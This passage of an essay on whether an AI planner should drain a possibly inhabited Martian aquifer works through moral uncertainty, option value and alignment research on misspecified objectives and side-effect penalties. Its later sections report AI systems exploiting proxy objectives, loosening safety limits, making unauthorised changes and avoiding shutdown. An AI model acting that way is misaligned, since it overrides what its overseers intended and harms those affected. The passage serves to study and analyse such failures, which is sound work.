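Many philosophers would reject the example because they don't think the scores of different moral theories can be compared. A theory's scores may rank the options and even show how much better one is than another, but their unit is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of View B's scores by ten doesn't change what View B recommends, but it lowers the credence needed to choose the other site from 0.9% to about 0.09%. Dividing them by ten raises it to about 8.4%.

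MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that some theories clearly share a scale. Two utilitarians might agree about everything except whether animals count. Saving a human life is presumably worth the same to both, which gives them a common unit. Views A and B are like this as long as they agree about people, which is why both give the other site +90. The reply works less well for a virtue ethicist, who may think draining the aquifer is arrogant and have no score for a town.

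For theories that share no scale, they suggest rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, so that each theory has equal weight. Applied to the three options here, this raises the credence needed for View B from 0.9% to about 9%. The figure is still about 9% with the larger stakes, so the swamping disappears. But the result now depends on which options are on the list, and if the two views really do agree about people, the adjustment would wrongly make them disagree.

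An absolute ban creates a harder problem. If ending a biosphere is infinitely wrong on one view, any credence in that view above zero makes the expected score of draining the aquifer minus infinity. But the planner should also have some tiny credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong to leave humanity with only one home. Refusing to build then scores minus infinity too, and the method can't choose between the two options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution, but note that ordinary decisions under uncertainty have the same problem, since nobody can be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. They also suggest treating an absolute ban as only a ranking of options, without numbers, so that it can't automatically outweigh every other view.

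### A moral parliament

The planner could also let the views bargain. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea and called it "a kind of metaphor". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop it. Each moral view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and then vote. They believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of a freak result. (Imaginary delegates, unlike real ones, never find out.)

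Suppose that View A has 80 delegates and View B has 20. Without a deal, View A's delegates expect an 80% chance of the aquifer and a 20% chance of the other site, which is worth 98 points to them. If they accepted the other site outright, they would lose 8 points. View B's delegates care far more about the aquifer than about, say, the launch schedule, so they could offer their votes on the schedule in exchange for the other site. Nobody has to compare one view's points with the other's. Raising the stakes to a million also doesn't give View A more delegates.

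If there is no other site, View A's delegates would lose 80 points by agreeing not to build, ten times as much as before. View B probably couldn't offer enough to make up for that, so it would lose the vote. Under expected choiceworthiness, with the original scores, a 20% credence in View B would have saved the cells. The parliament prevents a view from dominating the decision by assigning huge scores, but it gives a minority view less protection when no compromise is available.

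It can also go round in circles. Imagine three views with equal numbers of delegates:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | Aquifer | Other site | Don't build |
| View 2 | Other site | Don't build | Aquifer |
| View 3 | Don't build | Aquifer | Other site |

If the delegates make no deals, two thirds of them prefer the aquifer to the other site, two thirds prefer the other site to not building, and two thirds prefer not building to the aquifer. A planner that held votes on pairs of options could get any result by choosing the order. Newberry and Ord say that settling everything in one enormous decision would remove this problem, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to. They admit that they haven't fully specified the rules, and that doing so may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

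## Irreversible loss and the value of waiting

A planner can act before resolving every disagreement about the cells if it postpones the one step that can't be undone, draining the aquifer. If it drains the aquifer and biologists later conclude that nothing else on Mars was alive, no one can bring the cells back. Waiting ten years also causes a permanent loss, because those years can't be recovered. But the planner can still build the town afterward, even if there was no good reason to wait.

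Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, brought the advantage of waiting into economics, and Claude Henry published closely related work in the same year. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open when the chooser will learn more before making it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest would permanently destroy any such information. By waiting, the government may learn whether the information is valuable before it decides whether to clear the forest. The argument requires an irreversible step, uncertainty about what would be lost, and some prospect of learning more.

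### A two-period model

Suppose that a settlement earns *b* in each of two periods. There is a probability *p* that the site has native life, and building over that life causes a loss of *D*, which is bigger than *b*. If the planner holds off during the first period, a survey will show for certain whether the life is there. The planner has three options:

- Settle now. It earns *b* twice and risks the loss, which gives 2*b* − *pD* on average.
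- Never settle. It earns nothing and destroys nothing, so the result is 0.
- Wait for the survey. If the site is lifeless, the planner builds and earns *b* in the second period. If there is life, it stays away, because *D* is bigger than *b*. The average is (1 − *p*)*b*.

Waiting beats settling now when (1 − *p*)*b* is more than 2*b* − *pD*, which rearranges to:

*D* > *b*(1 + *p*)/*p*

If the chance of native life, *p*, is 1%, waiting is the better choice once *D* is more than 101*b*. A planner that compares only settling now with never settling will settle whenever *D* is below 2*b*/*p*, or 200*b*. It will therefore settle when it should wait if *D* is between 101*b* and 200*b*.

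| Loss if the planner builds over life | Settle now | Never settle | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50*b* | 1.5*b* | 0 | 0.99*b* |
| 150*b* | 0.5*b* | 0 | 0.99*b* |
| 300*b* | −*b* | 0 | 0.99*b* |

In the bottom row, the now-or-never planner makes the opposite mistake and gives up a site that is 99% likely to be lifeless. The option to wait therefore helps the settlers when people value alien life very highly.

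Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that quasi-option value doesn't come from a dislike of risk, and the planner here just picks the option with the best average outcome. Quasi-option value also can't be negative, because the planner can always ignore what it learns.

The value of waiting is easy to overstate, though. With *D* at 150*b*, a planner that has already decided to hold off gains 0.99*b* from the survey, because it would not build later without the results. But settling at once would have given it 0.5*b*, so waiting makes it only 0.49*b* better off. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates these two quantities, the value of learning if one preserves and the net value of preserving. Designers need the net value to decide whether a planner should wait.

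A real town would last for more than two periods. If it earned *b* in each of 100 periods and the survey still took only one, waiting would be better once *D* exceeded 199*b*, but the now-or-never planner would still build at any *D* below 10,000*b*. The loss that justifies waiting is therefore somewhat larger for a longer-lasting town, but the now-or-never planner builds too soon over a far wider range of losses.

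The robots have already found cells at the aquifer, so the remaining question is whether the cells live anywhere else. Suppose the planner counts a loss of *D* only if this is the sole population, and thinks that is 50% likely. By the same formula, waiting is better if *D* is more than 3*b*, so the planner can justify searching elsewhere first even if it places very little value on microbes.

The model doesn't specify the size of *D*, which may matter more than the option to wait. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that quasi-option value justified keeping more forest, but made much less difference than the ordinary valuation of the forest.

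### Settling in a way that people could undo

McKay, an astrobiologist especially concerned with a second genesis (life that began independently of life on Earth), would rather make human exploration of Mars reversible than postpone it. *Mars Astrobiology and Planetary Protection* (McKay, 2021) proposes "biologically reversible exploration", in which people may carry microbes to Mars as long as they could later remove them. McKay points out that Mars is already contaminated. The Phoenix lander alone took about 100,000 microbes there in 2008.

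Removing Earth bacteria from the surface of Mars may be feasible. Ultraviolet sunlight kills exposed bacteria within minutes, and those sheltered inside a spacecraft stay dormant because they are too cold and dry to grow. A clean-up crew would collect the hardware and throw the nearby soil into the air, where sunlight could sterilise it. Because the bacteria don't multiply, the work grows only in proportion to what people have brought. McKay thinks exploration is reversible in this sense in Antarctica but not in Australia, where introduced rabbits have spread widely.

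In the model, settlers with a removable town build at once and leave if the survey finds life, at a clean-up cost of *C*. Their average payoff is (2 − *p*)*b* − *pC*. With *p* at 1% and *C* at 10*b*, that is 1.89*b*, almost twice the payoff from waiting. At the same *p*, building at once is better than waiting as long as *C* is below 100*b*.

A settlement is reversible only if its people would leave. Engineers can design a habitat that can be dismantled, but settlers who had raised children in it might be unwilling to give it up to protect bacteria, and it is hard to imagine who would force them to. A planner that relied on reversibility would have to include the chance of refusal in its estimate of the chance of destroying the alien life.

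The proposal also fails underground. Sunlight doesn't reach an aquifer, and the water would spread microbes through it and might let them grow, so nobody could realistically clean it afterwards. McKay therefore wants anything that goes below the surface to be "rigorously sterile". But sterile pumps would not make draining the aquifer reversible. The planner could sensibly build a removable town over the buried ice now and leave the aquifer shut until it knows more.

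### The long reflection

A survey can show that the cells are there, and perhaps that they are the only life there, but it can't show what they are worth. Some philosophers think humanity should answer questions like that before it does anything irreversible on a large scale. EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes the long reflection as a period for working out how best to realise humanity's potential, after people have reduced the risk of extinction to an acceptable level. Toby Ord has suggested that it might last for centuries or more, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a million-year delay would lose only 0.1% of a billion-year future.

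The case for such a pause is mostly historical. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on Substack, argues that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and that it would be surprising if ours were the first society with no serious moral errors left. It also suggests that advanced AI could do more of the thinking in a few years than humans could in 1,000, so the pause would delay settlement much less. AI may speed up the thinking that much, but people might still need a generation to accept a conclusion that machines had reached in three years.

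Robin Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) calls the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". The EA Forum entry reports one criticism that the plan is circular, because making humanity safe enough to reflect would require large, irreversible decisions on matters such as space colonisation, which are among the decisions people were going to reflect on. MacAskill has since broadened the idea. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* treats the long reflection as one possible version of "viatopia", a state in which society is on course for a very good future, though people do not yet know what that future is.

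The circularity is a serious problem for a pause that covers everything, but much less so for a pause that covers one aquifer, because humanity's safety hardly depends on pumping that water. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* argues for reflecting while expanding, on the grounds that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. The planner could do that too, since settlers living over the ice would probably learn a good deal about Mars and about how much they minded leaving the cells alone.

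But waiting for moral reflection is worthwhile only if the reflection is likely enough to resolve the question. Suppose biologists have confirmed that the life exists, and the planner thinks there is a 10% chance that destroying it would be a loss of 15*b* and a 90% chance that it would be no loss at all. Settling now gives 2*b* − 1.5*b* = 0.5*b*. If one period of reflection were certain to resolve the question, waiting would give 0.9*b*. If reflection had only an even chance of resolving it, waiting would give 0.45*b*, and the planner should settle now. Waiting is better only if the chance of resolving the question is above about 56%, which seems optimistic for a dispute about the moral status of bacteria.

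If the possible loss were higher, at 30*b*, settling now would be worse than never settling, so the planner would lose nothing by waiting, however slim the chance of an answer. Moral uncertainty therefore justifies a long wait mainly when the planner already has too much doubt to settle.

### The costs of a delay

At 1%, waiting gains the planner nothing 99 times out of 100. That is acceptable if the delay only means a smaller harvest, but a settlement intended as a refuge might come too late for the disaster it was meant to protect against. The designers should include that risk in *b*. The risk makes waiting less attractive at an irreplaceable site, but makes little difference where a second-best site can provide the refuge in the meantime.

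A rival agency might take the site while the planner waits. Suppose there is a 25% chance of this, with *D* at 150*b* and *p* at 1%. A planner that counts only its own earnings, but counts the loss of life whoever causes it, values waiting at about 0.37*b* and building at once at 0.5*b*, so it builds at once.

Yet a planner that also counted the rival's earnings would value waiting at about 0.87*b*. If the rival builds, the world gets the same town and the same risk as if the planner had built right away. If the rival doesn't build, the survey goes ahead. So the possibility that others won't wait is a reason to hurry only for a planner that cares who ends up with the town.

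There can be good reasons to care about a rival, who might be careless or dangerous. In *How to Make the Future Better*, the research organisation Forethought warns that a country or company that grabbed enough of the solar system's resources could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Forethought suggests delaying widespread settlement through treaties or norms, which might take effect only when the space economy reached, say, 1% of the Earth's. An agreement would be easier to reach before then, while few people have much to lose by it, but it might not hold once there was water to fight over.

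The survey in the model is perfect, but real surveys miss things. With *D* at 150*b*, a survey that missed hidden life more than about a third of the time would be worse than no survey, because the planner would lose a period's earnings and still destroy the life too often. McKay has proposed a robotic check of any landing site before astronauts arrive, using a drill that reaches one to ten metres down. That might clear the site for landing, but it would reveal very little about water far below it.

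Drilling deeper is riskier. In December 2025, the National Academies published a science strategy for human missions to Mars. One of its proposed campaigns, described in SpacePolicyOnline's *Human Exploration of Mars Gets a Science Strategy*, would drill two to five kilometres down, to where scientists think there is liquid water. According to Wall's *1st human missions to Mars should hunt for signs of life*, the strategy also calls for changing protection guidelines so that crews can work in regions that might "even harbor" life. McKay also thinks the search for life may need people. If so, some of the knowledge that is supposed to come before settlement can't be gathered until settlers, or at least scouts, are on Mars.

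A drill carrying Earth microbes could kill alien life and spoil the evidence of it. A 1964 COSPAR resolution, quoted in the National Academies' *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), warned that contamination might "prevent for all time an unequivocal result". After such contamination, waiting would be pointless because no later survey could distinguish native life from microbes brought from Earth.

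The drilling must be gentler when more is at stake. If *D* is 150*b*, even a clumsy survey is better than building at once, unless its chance of destroying the life is about a third or higher. If *D* is 10,000*b*, a survey with more than a 1% chance of destroying the life is worse than never going. People who value the cells more should therefore be more reluctant to allow a search for them.

### When to stop

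Each survey that finds no life makes the next one less valuable, so at some point it is better to stop surveying. Suppose each survey takes one period and detects hidden life 80% of the time. With *p* at 1%, the first survey is worth waiting for if *D* is more than about 126*b*. If it finds nothing, *p* falls to about 0.2%, and a second is worthwhile only if *D* is more than about 620*b*. If that also finds nothing, a third is worthwhile only if *D* is more than about 3,100*b*. A planner that puts the loss *D* at 150*b* should therefore do one survey and, if it finds nothing, build.

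This works only if the planner fixes *D* beforehand. Otherwise, someone who wanted to keep the settlers out could raise it after every clean result, and someone who wanted the water could lower it.

Once a survey has found life, no such calculation can set an end to the wait. The period of biological exploration, COSPAR's existing protection period for Mars, is a poor model because it restarts with every launch. People have also grown impatient with it. The NASA directive that Cowing reproduced in September lists its extension to 50 years among the conservative measures that accumulated while human missions did not happen.

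A waiting period is better defined by a list of tasks than by a number of years. *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope* (Cowing, 2026) describes an international working group that is deciding which studies of Mars should be done before people arrive. Its members are identifying which features of the planet human arrival would change, and they plan to rank studies by criteria such as scientific return and urgency. *Mars Science Scope Prior to the Arrival of Humans (MSSPAH)* (Thiessen, Vago and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group had split into teams for geology, life and climate and was finishing the first of its tasks. The group only advises space agencies, so nobody has to finish the list before landing, but a planner could treat a list like this as binding. However, scientists can always think of another study, and the list could grow faster than the robots worked through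 it.

So the list also needs an expiry date. For decisions that people are not yet wise enough to make, Forethought recommends commitments that lapse unless someone renews them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and had them in force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in Intelsat.

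Forethought also mentions measuring the term by computation instead of calendar time. That might suit a pause for moral reflection, if machines do the reflecting. It would work badly for a study of the aquifer, because a fast enough system could use up all the allotted computation before a slow-growing cell had divided once.

For the aquifer, the agencies could agree on a 20-year hold and write down at the start which findings would allow pumping. One might be that the same community lives in several other, unconnected aquifers. Anyone who wanted to extend the hold would have to name a study that could change the decision and say when it would finish. If nobody could, the agencies would have to vote on what they knew. They might well vote to leave the water alone for good, and the settlers could then stop including it in their plans. If the agencies missed the deadline, the pumps should stay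 off until they voted, because the town could melt ice for another year.

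## What a planner does to anything its objective omits

A 20-year hold protects the aquifer only if somebody thinks to impose one. Suppose the engineers gave the planner an objective about water, people and cost, and imposed no hold because it never occurred to them that the brine might be inhabited. The planner may then wipe out the cells, even though killing them is not one of its goals.

People have harmed other species many times while pursuing other goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the example of cutting down a rainforest. The people who do it don't intend to harm the animals, and the animals fare better than if someone had set out to torture them, but losing the forest is still a catastrophe for them.

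The objective that engineers write down is usually a proxy for what they want, as a spore count is for cleanliness. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that, for the system, the proxy is the objective. Its example is software that is meant to reduce crime by allocating police officers, but learns from arrests. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the software sends even more police there, and it can't detect this mistake from the arrest figures.

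### The omission theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of the problem. A person wants more of several attributes of the world, but a robot is given an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point, increasing one means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

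Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's score always rises when a named attribute rises, and the robot eventually settles in a final state, then every unnamed attribute ends at its minimum. If an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

The minimum might be tolerable, so this alone doesn't guarantee a disaster. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's total value eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes:

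- Changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. If each extra unit of resources devoted to an attribute adds less value than the last, a trade that was worthwhile at the start eventually stops being so.

The paper's example is a website that ranks posts. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. Total value rises at first, which would please designers who looked only at the early results, but then it levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

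The theorem doesn't apply to every objective. A planner told to secure 30 units of water, and no more, could stop at 30, but it would have no reason to avoid spoiling the rest, for instance by dumping waste heat in it. The danger is greatest with a planner whose score keeps rising with every extra litre or settlement, as it would under an unlimited expansionist value.

### A hundred units of water

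Suppose the aquifer holds 100 units of water. The town uses *x* units and leaves *y*, so *x* + *y* = 100. People value both, with diminishing returns, and the true value is √*x* + √*y*.

The best plan is an even split, which gives √50 + √50, or about 14.1. A planner told to maximise only √*x* takes everything, and the true value is √100 + √0 = 10, the same as before the planner arrived, when all the water was in the ground. Taking the last ten units is especially harmful, since it adds about 0.5 to the planner's score and removes about 3.2 from the value people place on water left in the ground.

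With square roots, the damage stops there. If the harm grew without limit as the last water disappeared, the total would keep falling, as in the second theorem.

Giving the native life a small weight in the objective may not protect it, because living things need a minimum amount of habitat. Suppose the cells die out if fewer than 20 units remain. The planner now maximises √*x* + *w*√*y*, where *w* is the weight on the native life and the second term counts only while the cells are alive.

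Taking all the water still scores 10. The most the planner can take while keeping the cells alive leaves exactly 20 units, which scores √80 + *w*√20, or about 8.94 + 4.47*w*. That reaches 10 only when *w* is at least about 0.24.

| Weight on native life | Water left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Extinct |
| 0.1 | 0 | Extinct |
| 0.2 | 0 | Extinct |
| 0.3 | 20 | Alive, with no margin |
| 0.5 | 20 | Alive, with no margin |
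| 1 | 50 | Alive, with plenty to spare |

So a planner that gives the cells a fifth of the weight people give them treats them as if it gave them none. The required weight also rises with the cells' needs. If they needed 50 units, *w* would have to be at least 0.41.

At weights from 0.24 to 0.5, the planner leaves only the minimum 20 units the cells need to survive. If biologists had estimated that minimum slightly too low, the cells would die anyway. If the planner had no information about the minimum, it would count each unit left behind as a little more life saved, and would leave the necessary 20 units only at weights of 0.5 or more.

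### Freezing or updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the robot keep every attribute that its objective omits exactly as it is, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. At the aquifer, however, keeping *y* fixed at 100 means pumping nothing, so this helps only if the town can get water elsewhere. The planner must also hold constant many things that nobody has listed, which they admit is difficult.

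The other repair is for people to keep revising the objective as the robot works, each time naming the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. The first units of water are worth far more in the town than in the ground, but once 50 units have been pumped, another unit is worth the same in either place. Someone who checked after every ten units could stop the pumps at 50. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or hinder them from changing its objective.

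The people also have to monitor the right thing. Someone who watched only the town's water tank would see no sign of trouble until the aquifer was empty.

### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to charge the planner for disrupting anything at all, so that nobody has to write the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a robot that would walk around a vase in its path but would still break eggs if someone asked for an omelette. They subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

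total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The number β sets how much weight the planner gives to disruption. A shorter walk doesn't justify breaking the vase, but a larger benefit can justify breaking the eggs.

Some earlier methods measured deviation by whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. They penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one, because neither can be undone. *Relative reachability* averages how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach. Suppose the aquifer has ten possible future states, all equally easy to reach, and four of them contain living cells. Killing the cells puts those four out of reach and does not affect the other six, so the deviation is 0.4.

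This works only if the planner's description of the aquifer includes the cells. If the description covers only volume, saltiness and temperature, the planner could pump out the brine, sterilise it and put it back. That would kill the only life on Mars, but the penalty would be zero because every state in the description would still be reachable.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

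reward = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable scores ÷ total attainable if it does nothing)

Suppose the planner's three extra goals at the aquifer are running a radio mast, growing wheat and keeping the native cells multiplying. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each. If it drains the aquifer, it could still score 10 on the radio mast, but 14 on wheat and 0 on the cells. Counting rises and falls alike, the scores change by 14, which is divided by the do-nothing total of 30. Multiplying the result by λ, which Turner and colleagues set to 0.67 by default, gives a penalty of about 0.31.

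Without the goal about cells, the penalty drops to 0.13, all of it for making wheat easier to grow. The method penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that could increase its abilities without penalty might do so by avoiding shutdown. But a working town makes almost everything on Mars easier, so the method could penalise the town more heavily than the extinction.

The extra goals don't have to be well chosen, at least in a simple world. Turner and colleagues tested the method with randomly generated goals in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. Five goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. When λ was above 1, though, the agent never finished its task.

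These results may not carry over to Mars. In a room with a few squares, almost any random goal depends on where the crate is. Most random goals for a planet would concern rocks and dust, and hardly any would depend on whether some cells in one aquifer were alive.

### Compared with what?

Both penalties need a baseline, the state of the world with which the planner compares the results of its actions. Krakovna and colleagues describe how each of the usual baselines can go wrong, and their cases have close parallels at the aquifer.

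| Baseline | How it goes wrong | At the aquifer |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | A robot takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it | The planner fights every natural change, such as slow freezing |
| The world if the robot had never acted | A robot earns a reward for saving a vase from the belt, then puts it back to break | The planner earns a reward for sealing a natural leak, then reopens it |
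| The world if the robot does nothing at this step | Doing nothing on a winding road means a crash, so a self-driving car can spill coffee for free | Once switching off the pumps would kill the cells, killing them in another way costs nothing |

The last of these, *stepwise inaction*, did best in their experiments. But a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has not broken it yet, so to catch delayed harm the planner must also compare how the future would unfold with and without its action. Some of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested looked only as far as the ninth step, whereas contamination might take decades to spread through an aquifer.

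Using an untouched Mars as the baseline also has a deeper problem. Marklund and colleagues propose to judge an AI system's performance partly against what would happen if nobody deployed it. On Earth, they argue, this baseline contains information about what people want, because people have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, will go on doing so, and evolved to suit the rest, including the oxygen in the air.

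Nobody has arranged Mars to suit human wishes, and people would die there without equipment. A planner that tried to infer human wishes from the state of the planet would find no sign that anyone wanted it left as it was. The argument from evolution does apply to the cells, which are presumably adapted to their brine as people are to Earth's air. But on this definition, killing them is a catastrophe only if the designers' own preferences take them into account.

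### What later work kept

Researchers still use these penalties, though more often as one part of a method than as the whole method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) has an agent predict the effects of an action before taking it, and again uses stepwise inaction as the baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the rate of harm, measured against a reference action. Designers must specify that action or take it from an existing policy, so they still face the problem of choosing a baseline.

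Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five aims for an agent. It should defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects (through attainable utility preservation) and only then do its task. At the aquifer, such a planner would wait for permission and answer honestly about what was in the brine, which would be a great improvement. But Nayebi also shows that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do harm on balance. The planner might still drain the aquifer if its supervisors approved.

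Much of the newer research checks what language models change without permission when they use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes, which matters more than the exact rates because newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

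When the researchers told three of the models to confirm before acting, unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71%, but task completion also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. That trade-off seems reasonable when a decision affects an aquifer, because a needless question delays the work by about forty minutes, while a wrong guess could destroy a biosphere.

However, a list of permitted actions also has a gap. The test counted only actions that the user had not authorised, so if the agencies had authorised the planner to pump Site 12, pumping would have counted as perfect behaviour regardless of what lived there.

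Looking before acting can also do harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines cases where merely reading something removes an option the agent needs later. Its researchers knew of no earlier benchmark with this feature. Drilling into the aquifer to see whether anything lives there is a physical example of the same problem.

### Treating the objective as evidence

The methods so far take the stated objective at face value and add to it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper led by Hadfield-Menell, treats it as evidence of what the designers wanted. The robot infers which true objectives could have led sensible designers to write the stated one, given the situations they had in mind. If those possible objectives give different values to a new situation, the robot avoids it.

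This applies well to the aquifer. Suppose the engineers wrote "maximise water" while testing the planner on lifeless ice. An engineer who cared nothing for native cells and one who cared a great deal about them would both have accepted that objective there. When the drill brings up living cells, the planner should infer that its instructions don't settle how to treat them. It could then build over the ice or ask the engineers what to do.

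According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the objective) in experiments. The survey also describes a version that asks the user about the most uncertain states.

As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in the training environment. Krakovna and colleagues object that it therefore can't correct an objective that was already wrong in that environment. If the engineers had tested the planner on wells on Earth, where everyone was happy for it to chlorinate the water, it would reasonably infer that cells in water have no value.

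The planner also needs to start with at least one candidate objective in which cells matter. Nearly everything on Mars is new, so a planner that avoided every unfamiliar situation might never leave the landing site. The natural solution is to ask people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recommends that a system keep learning what people want after deployment, partly by asking them about outcomes it is unsure of.

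### Do models already know better?

An obvious objection is that nobody would give a modern planner only the formula √*x*. The model that planned Perseverance's drives was trained on a vast amount of human writing. The training data for a model like that probably included texts about planetary protection, extinct species and scientists who long to find life on Mars. An engineer who asked it for a water supply would not need to mention native cells, just as someone who asks a builder for an extension does not need to say that the neighbours must not be harmed. On this view, a planner can value things that its instructions omit, and the omission theorem describes a kind of machine that people have mostly stopped building.

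I think this is largely right about ignorance, but it doesn't settle how such a planner would act.

Marklund and colleagues argue that a very capable system maximising a fixed objective based on outcomes has this problem even if the objective was learned from human ratings. In one example, an AI system running a power grid has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them.

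They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what the designers want. Here *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about even the most attainable outcome. *D* is larger when an arbitrary objective would do much worse than the designers can accept.

The bound can be enormous or fairly modest. Suppose the designers need a score of at least 0.5, an arbitrary objective would get about 0.01, and *p* is one in a billion. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. Language models learn from far more text than that, though only some of it concerns what people value. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real case could need millions of terabytes, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Since the bound is a minimum, meeting it wouldn't prove that an objective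 was safe.

Their main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People who trust language models would reject this assumption, since training on text about the dodo's extinction presumably teaches a model something about why losing a Martian microbe would be bad. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. How far real models generalise is an empirical question.

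Limiting how hard a system optimises helps too. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably constrained system can do better than no system, even with a poor objective. In the water example, a planner whose pumps could extract only 50 units would produce 14.1, while one with better pumps would produce 10. Developers already do something similar when they keep a model close to its pretrained version during later training, which may also help preserve what it learned from human writing.

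Human writers don't value microbes very highly. A model trained on their writing would probably give the cells a weight above zero, but in the water example any weight below 0.24 still leads to extinction.

A model can also see a relevant fact and fail to act on it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested agents in environments that contained solutions to their tasks. On one benchmark, the agents found the solution in 79 to 81% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50%. On another, they saw documentation for a command that returned the complete answer in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have ignored the answer because using it looked like cheating. Still, a planner that reads "living cells detected" in a drilling report and moves on to the next borehole would make the same kind of mistake. Similarly, models in the office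 tests acted on 38.8% of the ambiguous requests, even though they had been told to ask when a request was unclear.

Even a thoughtful model could reintroduce the old problem. To schedule thousands of deliveries, pumps and work crews, it would probably write the schedule as a mathematical problem and pass it to a conventional optimiser, which maximises only the formula it receives. The model might leave the cells out of that formula even if it gives weight to them in its own reasoning. Engineers can check for this by changing "alive" to "dead" in the site data and running the optimiser again. If the plan and its score stay the same, the formula has left the cells out.

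## Who supplies the judgement: written guidance, people or the model

Engineers who find that the formula omits the cells still have to decide what to add. They could consult the guidance an AI company has written for its model, ask people, or let the model work it out.

### OpenAI's rulebook at the aquifer

Space agencies would probably build their planner on a general-purpose model, as JPL did for Perseverance's drives, and the planner would inherit whatever guidance the model's maker had trained into it. OpenAI's guidance is called the Model Spec, and the edition in OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own unbreakable rules come first. Instructions from the developer who builds an application rank lower, followed by those from the application's users.

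On Mars, the agencies would be the developer and the settlers would be the users. If the settlers wanted to leave the cells alone and the agencies wanted the water, the planner would obey the agencies. Text that the model only reads has no authority. If a biologist wrote "stop pumping" in a drilling report, the planner could treat the sentence as information, but not as an order.

The unbreakable rules mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophic risks, physically harm people, break the law or undermine the chain of command. The ban on breaking the law looks like the best protection for the cells, because a government that licensed the settlement could write COSPAR's limits into the licence. The end of all life on Mars might count as a catastrophe, but a model could just as reasonably assume that OpenAI meant catastrophes for people.

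Under a separate rule, the model should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", prefer whatever disrupts users and non-users least, and make backups before taking a step that can't be undone. In OpenAI's example, someone asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and a good model offers to archive them instead. This rule clearly favours building over the ice, at least until the agencies have authorised the pumping. But nobody can archive an ecosystem, and a planner that took the advice too literally might freeze a few samples, treat them as a backup and start pumping.

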